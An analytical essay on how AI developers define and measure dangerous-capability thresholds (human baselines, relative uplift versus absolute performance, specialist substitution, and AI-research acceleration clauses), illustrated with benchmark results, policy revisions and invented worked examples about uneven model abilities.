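The model's score *m* also depends on how testers combine repeated attempts. SecureBio averages a model's results over at least ten runs of its virology test. On ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark that OpenAI used on Astra, a task earns full credit if any of five attempts succeeds completely. A model that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts would score 30% by averaging and 83% by the best of five. The best of five may better indicate what a patient attacker could achieve, but it can't be fairly compared with the score of an expert who tried once.

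Safety training also makes the score harder to interpret, because models refuse some questions. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get an upper bound on ability. On the multiple-choice test in the table, this raises Astra from well below the pass mark to well above it. SecureBio instead leaves out refused questions, which would give Astra roughly 86% on the same test. Both methods put Astra above the pass mark, but both rely on an assumption about the questions it refused.

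#### Time, tools and cost

A model can more easily match an expert who has ten minutes and no reference books than the same expert with a day and a library. If the aim is to compare the model with what experts can do in their jobs, the experts should have the time and tools they normally use. Some of those tools now include AI, which makes *e* harder to define.

Cost also matters, because it affects how many people can use a model. A model that equals an expert but costs a hundred times the expert's fee gives few people access to anything new, while a slightly worse model that costs pennies may reach far more people. The pass marks in OpenAI's table of tests are based on scores alone, so the expensive model passes and the cheap one may fail.

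### What makes a human baseline sound

Readers can check these choices only if the developer reports them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, says a report should state how many people took part, what their qualifications were, and how the testers recruited them. The report should also describe the resources participants had and any differences between their test and the model's. If the human figure is neither an average nor the same measure used for the model, the report should briefly justify the choice. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another reference point, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement.

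*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found that they included many of the details inconsistently and omitted a few. Reporting is also incomplete outside biology. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined reports on 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images and found that 49 gave a human baseline. Only one of those 49 stated a time limit for the people who took the test.

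The number of participants matters especially for a percentile. With 12 experts, the 80th percentile depends on the few highest scores, and its 90% confidence interval runs roughly from the seventh-lowest score, just above the middle of the group, to the highest. OpenAI's pass mark of 36.4% for unpublished procedures comes from a group of this size, so a model that scores a few points above or below it may or may not match the top fifth of such scientists. Astra's result on the virology test is less uncertain, because the baseline used three times as many people and the gap between the baseline and Astra's 55.8% is large.

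How participants are recruited can matter more than how many there are. People who agree to sit a long test for a fee may be less expert or less motivated than those who would matter in a real project. Recruiting more people in the same way would make the estimate of *e* more precise but would not correct any resulting bias.

### The argument for testing the model alone

A practical advantage of an absolute anchor is that once the questions and the human baseline exist, testers can apply them to each new model without recruiting anyone. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and delivered preliminary findings four days later. By contrast, the laboratory trial that the METR essay describes, with 153 novices, lasted eight weeks and required more than a year of dedicated work from a team of four. Four new frontier models came out while the participants were in the laboratory.

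The trial and the benchmarks differ less in cost than in the time they take. The METR essay puts the trial at $1.9 million, the Virology Capabilities Test at an estimated $0.4 million, and LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, at $2.9 million. Testers can reuse a benchmark, which lowers its cost per model, but models often overtake the experts within months, and the benchmark is then much less useful for ruling out danger. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that this had happened to most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk, though at the time it named the virology test as an exception. OpenAI is now considering retiring two of its four tests for the same reason.

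Repeating a test also gives comparable results, because if the questions and conditions stay the same, a change in *m* comes from the model or from chance. In a trial, the change may also come from a different group of participants, or from participants having learned more about using AI since the last trial. Test results are no longer comparable if the model was trained on the test material. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses publicly known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had learned about some of them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one, and succeeded with that. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

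The argument in principle for these thresholds is that *m* describes what matters for dangers in which a model acts alone or almost alone. These dangers account for more of the possible harm as models do more work without supervision.

### From a test score to what people can do

The main objection to an absolute anchor is that a model's test score doesn't measure how much the model changes what people can do. A model that matches or outscores experts on virology questions (*m* ≥ *e*) may add nothing for a user who could find the same answers elsewhere, who asks the wrong questions, or who lacks the manual skill to carry out the advice. A model that scores below *e* may still provide a large uplift (*a* − *u*).

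Defenders of the virology test reply that it was designed to reduce this gap. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* points out that models had already outscored experts on a test of theoretical knowledge relevant to weapons, where OpenAI's o1 scored around 87% and experts 60%. The article argues that the virology test appears to answer doubts about whether such knowledge is of practical use, because its questions cover problems that arise in the laboratory.

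This is only a partial answer. A written description of a failed experiment already contains the observations that someone thought relevant, while a person at the bench first has to notice them. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* acknowledges a similar limit in benchmarks built around images selected for scientific papers, which may miss the ambiguity of everyday work. In the trial described by METR, models that outscored most experts on written tests did not significantly improve novices' success across the three core laboratory tasks combined.

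A better reply is that a capable model is a warning sign even before people learn to use it. The METR essay notes that a trial measures the model's ability combined with the participants' ability to use it. In that trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although the models could interpret images, which might have helped with troubleshooting. Users may improve with practice, and other companies may spend months building tools that make a model more useful, so *a* can rise long after release while *m* stays the same. Safeguards take months to develop, so a developer that waits for a trial to show large uplift may not have them ready. If the model's weights are public, the developer could not add safeguards to copies already in circulation.

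The strength of this reply depends on why *a* is low. If users have not yet learned to ask good questions, the gap should shrink as they learn, and a high *m* is an early sign of uplift. If they lack manual skill, equipment or materials, practice with the model will not supply them. A benchmark score does not show which case applies. It is also a poor guide to when safeguards should become stricter, because the same warning has applied to every leading model since 2025 and so does not identify which future model needs more protection.

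OpenAI applied the precautionary reasoning to Astra. The model passed three of the four written tests when refusals were counted as correct, and the company decided to treat it as High in biology. It said further laboratory studies of uplift might eventually change that conclusion.

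## Thresholds based on replacing specialists or speeding up research

Some thresholds fall between the relative uplift anchor and the absolute performance anchor. A model meets a substitution threshold when it can replace scarce specialists, and an acceleration threshold when AI speeds up research progress by a stated factor. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is now a substitution threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have acceleration thresholds for AI research, as well as thresholds for a model that can do the researchers' work itself.

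### Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic has worded this threshold in three ways since March 2025. The July version of the policy kept the May 2026 wording.

| | March 2025 (v2.1) | February 2026 (v3.0) | May 2026 (v3.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses the model | State programmes with moderate resources and expert teams | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs |
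| What the model does | "Substantially uplift" the programme's ability to develop weapons | "Significantly help" the team make or obtain weapons and deploy them | "Functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, so that the team can complete the whole process |
| Baseline | The world in 2023 | Not stated | The same team with the best AI models of 2023, which would have to recruit a world-leading specialist |
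| Scale of harm | Not stated | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The 2025 threshold was partly absolute, although the word "uplift" suggests a relative measure. In an appendix, Anthropic defined the threshold as raising people with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the capabilities of a world-class state weapons team. This definition sets the level people must reach with AI assistance, using an expert team as the standard. It doesn't fit well with the main text, in which the state programme already has experts.

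The February 2026 version dropped this definition and kept only "significantly help". A model can significantly help a capable team by saving it months of reading and data analysis, even if the team's main obstacle remains. Read literally, the threshold could therefore cover such a model, provided that the weapon was destructive enough.

The one reason Anthropic's changelog gives for the May revision is to "better track the threat model of concern". In the new text, Anthropic ties that concern to the scarce human expertise that is "currently the primary barrier" to developing novel weapons, so the threshold now depends on whether a model removes that barrier.

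The May revision made the threshold harder to meet in one respect and easier in another. A model that speeds up a team's work without replacing any specialist could meet the February wording but not the May one. But the May wording includes a model that could replace a specialist in work on a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, which the February wording left out because it applied only to far worse weapons.

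### What a substitution threshold compares

A substitution threshold requires one more quantity. Let *s* be a team's success rate when it recruits a specialist and does not use the new model. As before, *u* is the team's success with the baseline tools and *a* is its success with the model. The model substitutes for the specialist if two conditions hold:

- *s* is much higher than *u*, so the team really needs the specialist.
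- *a* is about as high as *s*, so the model does the specialist's job.

Suppose a construction firm with good engineers wants to build concert halls in an unusual shape, and only a few hundred acousticians in the world could design them. A hall counts as a success if it meets an agreed acoustic standard. The numbers are invented.

| Case | *u* | *s* | *a* | Uplift | Does the model replace the acoustician? |
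|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, unusual hall | 5% | 60% | 30% | 25 points | No |
| Model B, unusual hall | 5% | 60% | 58% | 53 points | Yes |
| Model A, ordinary hall | 55% | 60% | 60% | 5 points | No, because the firm hardly needs one |

Model A makes the firm six times as successful with the unusual hall, which would pass most relative thresholds. But the firm would still do twice as well with an acoustician. Replacing a specialist therefore requires more than a large uplift. In Anthropic's threshold, the team "could" complete the process with the model, but the threshold doesn't give a success rate, so it leaves open how close *a* has to be to *s*.

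#### What the team still contributes

The model can rely on people for part of the work. In the example, the firm still supplies the money, the site, the builders, and engineers who can check a calculation. The team in Anthropic's threshold likewise contributes funding, practical work, and the knowledge of people with recent doctorates. The model could therefore meet the threshold even if its success alone, *m*, were zero because it cannot do physical work.

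Written tests are also a poor measure of whether a model can replace a specialist. A model that outscores the specialist may still miss problems that nobody has asked about. If the rest of the team can catch its mistakes, a model may be an adequate replacement even though it makes more of them than the specialist.

The most direct test would give a harmless task of similar difficulty to teams with the baseline tools, teams with a specialist, and teams with the model. An ordinary uplift trial leaves out the specialist teams, so it can measure *a* − *u* but not whether *a* is close to *s*. Adding those teams would be difficult when only a few hundred people in the world qualify as specialists.

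#### Why scarcity matters

Anthropic defines the scarce group as a "small number" of world-leading specialists and gives "hundreds" as an example. If only a few hundred people can do the work and nearly all of them would refuse, most groups that want a weapon cannot recruit the person they need. A model can advise any number of groups at once. Each group gains no more than it would have by hiring a specialist, but many more groups can get that help. This suggests that a threshold based on replacing specialists tracks the risk better than one based on "significant help".

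A threshold based on replacing specialists could miss a model that makes them less scarce. If the model let a team rely on one of ten thousand good specialists instead of one of a few hundred top ones, recruitment would become much easier. But the team would still need to recruit someone, so the model might not meet the threshold.

The standard for safeguards is still relative. Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic recommends, as it does for known weapons, that the developer show convincingly that neither use of the model nor theft of its weights makes such an attack "significantly more likely". A developer could therefore decide that a model crosses the threshold by comparing it with a specialist, and still have to estimate uplift to show that its safeguards are good enough.

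### Thresholds for automating AI research

Developers worry about automated AI research mainly because it could make other risks develop faster. Anthropic warns that automated research could speed up AI progress so much that the other threats in its policy all develop very quickly. OpenAI expects that new capabilities and risks could emerge faster than it can identify and mitigate them with its current oversight.

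The three companies' current thresholds contain seven separate clauses.

| Clause | What must happen | Compared with | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | Its own research staff | Absolute |
| Anthropic, acceleration | AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation | The rate expected without AI's help, and the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much | Mixed |
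| OpenAI, High | The model has the same impact as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 | Mixed |
| OpenAI, Critical, leading indicator | There is a "superhuman research-scientist agent" | Human research scientists | Absolute |
| OpenAI, Critical, lagging indicator | The model produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time, for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 | Mixed |
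| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has "substantially" accelerated AI progress | Historical rates | Mixed |
| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | The model can fully automate the work of "any team" of AI capabilities researchers, at about the same cost | Its own research teams | Absolute |

None of the seven is purely relative, because comparing the pace of research with the past does not quite measure uplift. A threshold of twice the historical rate is fixed, so whether researchers reach it does not depend on how fast they would work today without AI. In that respect it resembles an assisted level, applied to a whole research effort instead of one person. These clauses are still partly relative, because they also require that AI caused the acceleration.

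#### Replacing the researchers

The replacement clauses compare *m* with *e*, the performance of the existing staff. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also limit the cost. If Anthropic's researchers cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work would meet its clause at $5 billion but not at $6 billion. Google DeepMind requires "approximately comparable" costs, so even $5 billion would be too much. Under both clauses, cheaper computing or higher salaries could bring an unchanged model over the threshold.

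The clauses also differ in how much of the staff the model has to replace. Anthropic's covers the "entire set" of research scientists and engineers, so it doesn't apply if even one job still needs a person. Google DeepMind's "any team" is ambiguous. It could mean that the model must be able to replace each team, which is close to Anthropic's standard, or that replacing one team is enough, in which case the model could meet the threshold much earlier.

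Anthropic's standard used to be far lower. Until the 2026 rewrite, it had one threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work and another for dramatically accelerating AI progress. Anthropic could establish that a model was below both by showing that the model could not independently do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic now says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

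OpenAI's leading indicator doesn't specify a cost or define "superhuman". *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the framework should define a superhuman research scientist, because models already outperform people at narrow tasks. It also argues that independent bodies should decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. According to the essay, self-improvement was the only tracked category for which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card listed no outside evaluators. The missing definition matters more when only OpenAI tests the model, particularly because its framework requires it to halt further development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards.

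#### An assistant for every researcher

OpenAI's High level for self-improvement has almost the same structure as Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. It compares a researcher who has the model with a researcher who has a human assistant. Suppose a researcher finished 10 experiments a quarter in 2024 and would have finished 16 with a very good engineer as an assistant. The model meets the standard if it raises the researcher's output to about 16. It could do this through many small pieces of help, without doing the engineer's job.

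The level is therefore relative, because it measures a gain over 2024, but it defines the size of that gain in terms of a human tier. That makes it more concrete than "significant", although OpenAI still has to estimate how much a good assistant would have added. That amount probably varies a lot between researchers, and it is unclear from the clause whether "every" researcher must gain this much or whether an average gain of this size is enough.

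OpenAI's tests for this category mostly measure *m*. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra describes tasks in which the model works on its own. In one, the model looks for real bugs in the company's research experiments that took researchers hours or days to fix. In another, it writes and optimises kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip, for OpenAI's own hardware. In a third, it improves the training of a small language model with limited time and computing power. The results indicate which parts of an assistant's job a model could do, but not how much more a researcher gets done with it.

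#### Measuring the speed of progress

Anthropic defines doubling the rate of AI progress as making as much progress in one year as one would otherwise see in two. Because yearly gains multiply, this takes more than twice the usual improvement. In the company's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, which gives a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two such years give 9 × 9, or 81, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold scaleup in one year.

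AI may speed up research on algorithms without producing more chips. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient for the combined gain to reach 81-fold. A 27-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency normally takes three years (3 × 3 × 3), so AI would have to triple the speed of algorithmic research to double the speed of progress overall.

The 2025 policy had a similar rule based on actual estimates. Anthropic estimated yearly growth between 2018 and 2024 at 4.2-fold for computing power, 2.8-fold for algorithms and 3-fold for improvements made after initial training. Multiplying these gives about 35, so two years of progress in one meant a scaleup of roughly 1,000-fold. If computing power still grew 4.2-fold, the other two sources would have had to advance about 2.7 times as fast as usual to reach that threshold. The factor of 3 was an informal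 estimate. If it had been 2, the yearly figure would have been about 24 and the threshold about 550-fold.

Researchers' productivity would probably have to more than double to meet Anthropic's threshold. The February 2026 policy referred to a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic acknowledged in April that this could be read as doubling researchers' productivity, and clarified that it meant doubling the overall progress of AI capabilities. The policy adds that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double its speed. If the speed of progress rose only with the square root of research effort, for example, productivity would have to quadruple.

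OpenAI's lagging indicator requires a much larger speedup, a fivefold acceleration sustained for several months. Its example is going from o1 to o3 in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. If the normal rate is Anthropic's ninefold scaleup per year, three months would give a scaleup of 1.7 at the normal rate, 3 at double that rate, and nearly 16 at five times that rate. The indicator is "lagging" because after three months at the fivefold speed, developers would already have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate. The superhuman agent, which OpenAI leaves undefined, is supposed to give earlier warning.

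Google DeepMind's acceleration level doesn't specify a speedup factor. It applies to a model that "has been used" to accelerate AI development, so it also describes something that has already happened.

### The July 2026 revision

Anthropic's April 2026 policy compared the speed of AI progress only with the speed Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions" to research, which made the threshold fully relative. The policy left open how to treat a case in which AI only prevented a slowdown. If new ideas became harder to find or computing power grew more slowly, AI might do just enough to keep progress at its old speed. Progress would then be much faster than it would have been without AI, but nobody would see an acceleration.

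In July, Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold. Progress must now be twice as fast as expected without AI's help, and also twice as fast as the fastest progress Anthropic has observed without such help over at least three model generations.

Let *h* be that fastest past rate, *c* the rate expected now without AI's help, and *r* the actual rate. The April condition was *r* ≥ 2*c*, and the July condition also requires *r* ≥ 2*h*. The table sets *h* at 1 and covers only this numerical part of the threshold.

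| Scenario | *c* | *r* | *r* / *c* | *r* / *h* | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles a steady rate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Met | Met |
| AI makes up for a slowdown | 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | Met | Not met |
| AI makes up for part of a larger slowdown | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.8 | Met | Not met |
| Computing power grows faster and AI helps a little | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | Not met | Not met |

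If a rate of 1 is a ninefold scaleup per year, as in Anthropic's example, a rate of 0.4 is a scaleup of about 2.4-fold. In the second scenario, AI therefore raises the year's scaleup from 2.4-fold to ninefold. To meet the July condition, it would have to raise it to 81-fold, which means multiplying the rate of progress by five instead of two.

The counterfactual comparison is now necessary but not sufficient. It still excludes the last scenario, in which most of the acceleration comes from extra computing power. But when progress would otherwise be slowing down, the past rate determines how fast progress must be to meet the threshold. If *c* fell to zero, AI would be responsible for all remaining progress and its uplift as a ratio would be infinite, yet the acceleration clause would not apply unless the overall rate doubled. The clause therefore combines a relative test with an absolute one,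 as does OpenAI's threshold for helping novices, which requires a model both to add enough and to bring people to a certain level.

The July revision also brought back the historical rate, which was the only rate used in Anthropic's 2025 rule. That rule applied if effective computing power grew by two years' worth in one year, whatever the cause. The April version replaced the historical rate with the counterfactual one and required that automation plausibly account for much of the change. The July version uses both rates. It also requires that continuing the trend "seems likely to" bring even greater acceleration, where the April version used "could".

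#### Reasons for and against it

Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. It argues that if the overall rate is constant or falling, there could be a strong case that the trend will continue rather than accelerate, as long as other factors keep cancelling out AI's contribution. The revision also has a practical advantage, because *h* comes from the record. Nobody can observe *c*, since no frontier developer is running the same research programme without AI.

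Even *h* is open to dispute, because someone has to decide when AI's contributions to research became significant. If the fastest period without much AI help had a rate of 1, the bar is 2, but it rises to 3 if a later period with a rate of 1.5 also counts as having had little AI help.

A flat overall rate may also be a poor guide to future rates. Suppose a temporary chip shortage lowers *c* to 0.4 and AI multiplies it by 2.5, leaving the overall rate at 1. When the shortage ends and *c* returns to 1, the same multiplier gives a rate of 2.5, well above the threshold, even if the models haven't improved. Anthropic's clause covers expected as well as observed acceleration, so the company could act before the shortage ended, but only if it foresaw the acceleration.

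The counterfactual rate is also more relevant to model theft. A rival that stole the model in the second scenario might make progress 2.5 times as fast as before, even though the industry had not sped up. Google DeepMind recommends strong security at its acceleration level because access to the model could help a threat actor develop more powerful ones. It adds that most of the acceleration will probably come from models built into how a company works, so the weights alone would be less useful to a thief.

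Anthropic's replacement clause might still apply when the acceleration clause does not, because an AI that does all the research can presumably replace the researchers. Neither clause covers a period in which AI accounts for most of the speed, people still do some essential part of the work, and the overall rate of research is flat.

### Evidence from software development

Developers can look for acceleration in their own work. Google DeepMind plans to do this in addition to running tests. It reasons that outsiders may try harder than its testers to get dangerous help from a model, but that no other group is likely to put much more effort into AI research than Google does. Developers still have to decide what to count. Trials with programmers, whose work overlaps with that of AI engineers, show how hard it is to measure even the time AI saves on individual tasks.

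METR ran the best-known randomized trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI use for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by about 20%. The models are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current tools. The mistaken estimates are more relevant now, because a company that asks its researchers how much AI helps them may get an answer that is wrong even about whether it speeds them up or slows them down.

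METR then ran a larger trial with newer tools and described the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the trial was missing some of the work where AI helped most. This is a serious problem for any relative threshold, because *u* becomes harder to measure as people come to depend on AI.

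A company could instead compare how much code its staff produce now with how much they produced in the past. This avoids asking anyone to work without AI, but the amount of code can rise faster than the amount of finished work. For example, if managers tell staff to double their number of code changes, they have a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. A change can also be free of errors without being very useful.

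Writing code is also only part of making software. Suppose coding takes 40% of the work behind a release, and AI makes it three times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases would rise by only 36%, and by only 67% even if coding took no time at all.

AI research has similar bottlenecks, since experiments need computing time and people have to decide which results to trust. The choice of measure could therefore decide whether a model meets a threshold. In the software example, coding speed triples, but the number of releases falls far short of doubling. Anthropic's acceleration clause avoids part of this problem by referring to progress in AI capabilities rather than researchers' productivity. OpenAI's High level refers to the model's "impact" on its researchers, which could mean how much work they do or the progress that results.

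## Models that are strong at some steps and weak at others

Just as slow steps limit how much AI speeds up research, weak steps limit how much it helps with almost any task that has several parts. Current models are strong at some parts of a task and weak at others, which researchers often call "jagged" intelligence. Human specialists have weak points too, but unlike models, if they can do the hard parts of a job, they can usually do the parts that everyone finds easy. A model's strengths and weaknesses, and how they fit with the user's, largely determine whether a relative uplift or an absolute performance anchor gives the earlier warning.

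### How uneven current models are

In April 2026, GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on the Virology Capabilities Test. In July, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reported results for the same model on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops in a picture. GPT-5.5 solved nine of them (11%) and Claude Fable 5 solved three (4%), while the three people tested averaged 96%.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested newer models on 544 questions meant to be easy for people. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Individual people averaged 91% on the quarter of the questions that they took. The models averaged only 86% when they had to answer four versions of a question correctly four times each. People didn't take this sixteen-try test, so the result doesn't show that models are less consistent than people.

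Different questions were hard for people and for models, which matters for thresholds. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but among the tasks where models were least accurate. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the test is weak evidence of how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

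Different companies' models also tend to have similar strengths and weaknesses. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI systems on 18 basic capabilities. Results varied more between capabilities than between model families. A user may therefore gain little by switching to another company's model for the weak steps.

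A model's skills can be uneven even within one subject. OpenAI's Astra models do very well on practical virology questions, but two pandemic experts who tested GPT-6.2 Astra found it weak at coming up with new ideas for biological threats, according to the system card that Turner quotes.

### A repair with four steps

Uneven ability across steps matters most when every step has to succeed. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production in which a mistake in any of several tasks can ruin the product. If each step succeeds or fails independently, the chance of completing the whole task is the chances of success at each step multiplied together.

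To repair an amplifier, a novice has to find the right circuit diagram, diagnose the fault, order a compatible part and fit it. Suppose an expert succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and therefore completes 66% of repairs (0.9⁴). When the novice has a model, whichever of the two is better at a step does that step. All the numbers in this example are invented.

In the first repair, the fault is hard to find but the new part simply plugs in. The model is bad at fitting parts because it often misreads photographs of the sockets.

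| Plug-in repair | Novice (*u*) | Model alone (*m*) | Novice with model (*a*) | Expert (*e*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the diagram | 90% | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Diagnose the fault | 20% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Order the part | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Fit the part | 80% | 5% | 80% | 90% |
| **Whole repair** | **13%** | **4%** | **62%** | **66%** |

The model alone completes 4% of repairs, fewer than the novice and far fewer than the expert. But with the model's help, the novice succeeds almost five times as often, an uplift of 49 percentage points.

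In the second repair, the fault is easier to find, but the novice has to solder a tiny chip and the model cannot help with that.

| Soldering repair | Novice (*u*) | Model alone (*m*) | Novice with model (*a*) | Expert (*e*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the diagram | 90% | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Diagnose the fault | 70% | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Order the part | 90% | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Fit the part | 5% | 0% | 5% | 90% |
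| **Whole repair** | **2.8%** | **0%** | **4.3%** | **66%** |

A written test can cover only the first three steps, and the model outscores the expert on all of them. A developer with an absolute threshold might therefore conclude that the model performs at expert level, although it adds only 1.5 points to the novice's success rate.

The uplift differs because of the novices, not the models. Swapping the two models would give success rates of 69% for the plug-in repair and 3.8% for the soldering repair, close to the original results. Uplift is large when the model is strong at the steps where the person is weak, and small when both are weak at the same step.

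The uplift, expressed as a ratio, is the product of the gains at each step. In the plug-in repair, the model multiplies the success rate by 1.06 for finding the diagram and by 4.5 for the diagnosis, and doesn't change the other two steps, so the uplift is a factor of 4.75. In the soldering repair, the gains are 1.06, 1.36 and 1.06, for a factor of 1.5. The steps that the model cannot improve also limit the overall success rate. Even if the model made the first three steps certain to succeed, the soldering repair would succeed only 5% of the time, compared with 80% for the plug-in repair.

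Large uplift can also appear long before the model matches an expert. Suppose the model in the plug-in repair starts no better than the novice at diagnosis and gradually improves. The uplift reaches 25 points when the model diagnoses 56% of faults correctly, compared with the expert's 90%. A relative threshold of 25 points therefore gives an earlier warning than an absolute threshold in the plug-in repair. In the soldering repair, only an absolute threshold based on the written steps gives any warning.

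Steps in real tasks are rarely independent, since a problem that stops someone at one step may also cause trouble at the next. But multiplying the success rates of the steps may be a reasonable approximation for models. In Kelly and colleagues' test, the twelve best models answered all versions of a question consistently only 2 to 8 percentage points more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

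### Averaging across the steps

An absolute threshold for a task with several steps needs a rule for combining the scores from each step. The table shows the scores for the two repairs under five such rules. The soldering, which the model cannot do, counts as zero.

| Rule | Model, plug-in repair | Model, soldering repair | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three written steps | 92% | 95% | 90% |
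| Average of all four steps | 70% | 71% | 90% |
| Geometric mean of all four steps | 44% | 0% | 90% |
| Lowest score | 5% | 0% | 90% |
| Product (success at the whole repair) | 4% | 0% | 66% |

Both models match the expert under the first rule and fall short under all the others. Whether they meet the threshold therefore depends on the rule, but no rule distinguishes the model that adds 49 points from the one that adds 1.5. The ordinary average doesn't even distinguish the model from the novice it helps in the plug-in repair, who also averages 70%.

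An ordinary average lets a strong step make up for a weak one. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, penalises weak steps much more. It suits tasks in which every step must succeed, because it ranks models by their chance of completing the task.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) shows how much the rule for combining scores can matter for a real model. Across ten areas of mental ability, GPT-5 had an ordinary average of 58% but a geometric mean of 16%. GPT-5 scored zero at storing long-term memories, so its geometric mean would have been zero too if Fourati had not replaced zero scores with a tiny positive number. Raising the memory-storage score to 30% would add only three points to the ordinary average, although it would remove the model's worst weakness.

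Weighting the scores by importance doesn't solve the problem. Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees which capabilities their work needed most and used the answers to rate how well AI systems suited each job. They acknowledge that this method doesn't check whether a system reaches the minimum level a task requires. A system could therefore get a good rating for a job it cannot finish.

### When users cannot tell good advice from bad

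The repair examples assume that the novice knows when to follow the model. In the plug-in repair, the novice should accept the model's diagnosis but ignore its instructions for fitting the part. The table shows what happens if the novice uses the model's advice differently.

| How the novice uses the model's advice | Success at the plug-in repair |
|---|---|
| Follows it only where the model is better | 62% |
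| Follows it half the time, at random | 19% |
| Never follows it | 13% |
| Always follows it | 4% |

A novice who always trusts the model does worse than one who doesn't have it.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and a model could divide work well. They collected answers from GPT-5-mini and more than 420 members of the public to questions on subjects such as science, long documents and deception. On 122 questions where the model was least confident, it got 37.7% right. Always picking the better of its answer and the people's majority answer would have raised this to 53.3%, but nobody knows in advance which answer is better. Across the full test, the best practical rule, which used each side's confidence, beat the model alone by only 0.4 percentage points. Specialists might spot more of the model's mistakes than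 these participants did.

Using a model also adds steps, because the user has to describe the problem and then recognise the right answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems. Three models from 2024 named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full description. When participants described the problem in their own words, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included one, and people without these models did better. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information.

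Medical students benefited much more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a model diagnosed 77.5% of cases correctly, and those without one 32.4%. Students probably know better than the public which symptoms to mention and whether an answer makes sense. The user's judgement also seems to limit performance in biological trials. Novices with a model often did worse than the model alone in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) suggests that novices may not recognise wrong or incomplete answers.

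An absolute threshold gives the earlier warning here, provided developers test the steps separately. A diagnosis test would show that the model matches an expert at the step where the novice most needs help, while a trial with users who can't tell the model's good advice from its bad advice would find little uplift. Uplift could then grow as users learn which advice to trust.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, explains why that learning may be slow. Learning where a model is reliable takes longer when it handles many kinds of task and its reliability varies sharply between them. Gans compares a model's knowledge to a bridge whose supports are alternately two and eight metres apart, with the longer spans more likely to give way. The average span is five metres, but people crossing spend 80% of their time on the long ones, so the average weighted by time is 6.8 metres.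 Users likewise run into a model's weak spots more often than a count of them would suggest. Someone who can see the supports can choose to use only the short spans, which makes even an unreliable bridge useful.

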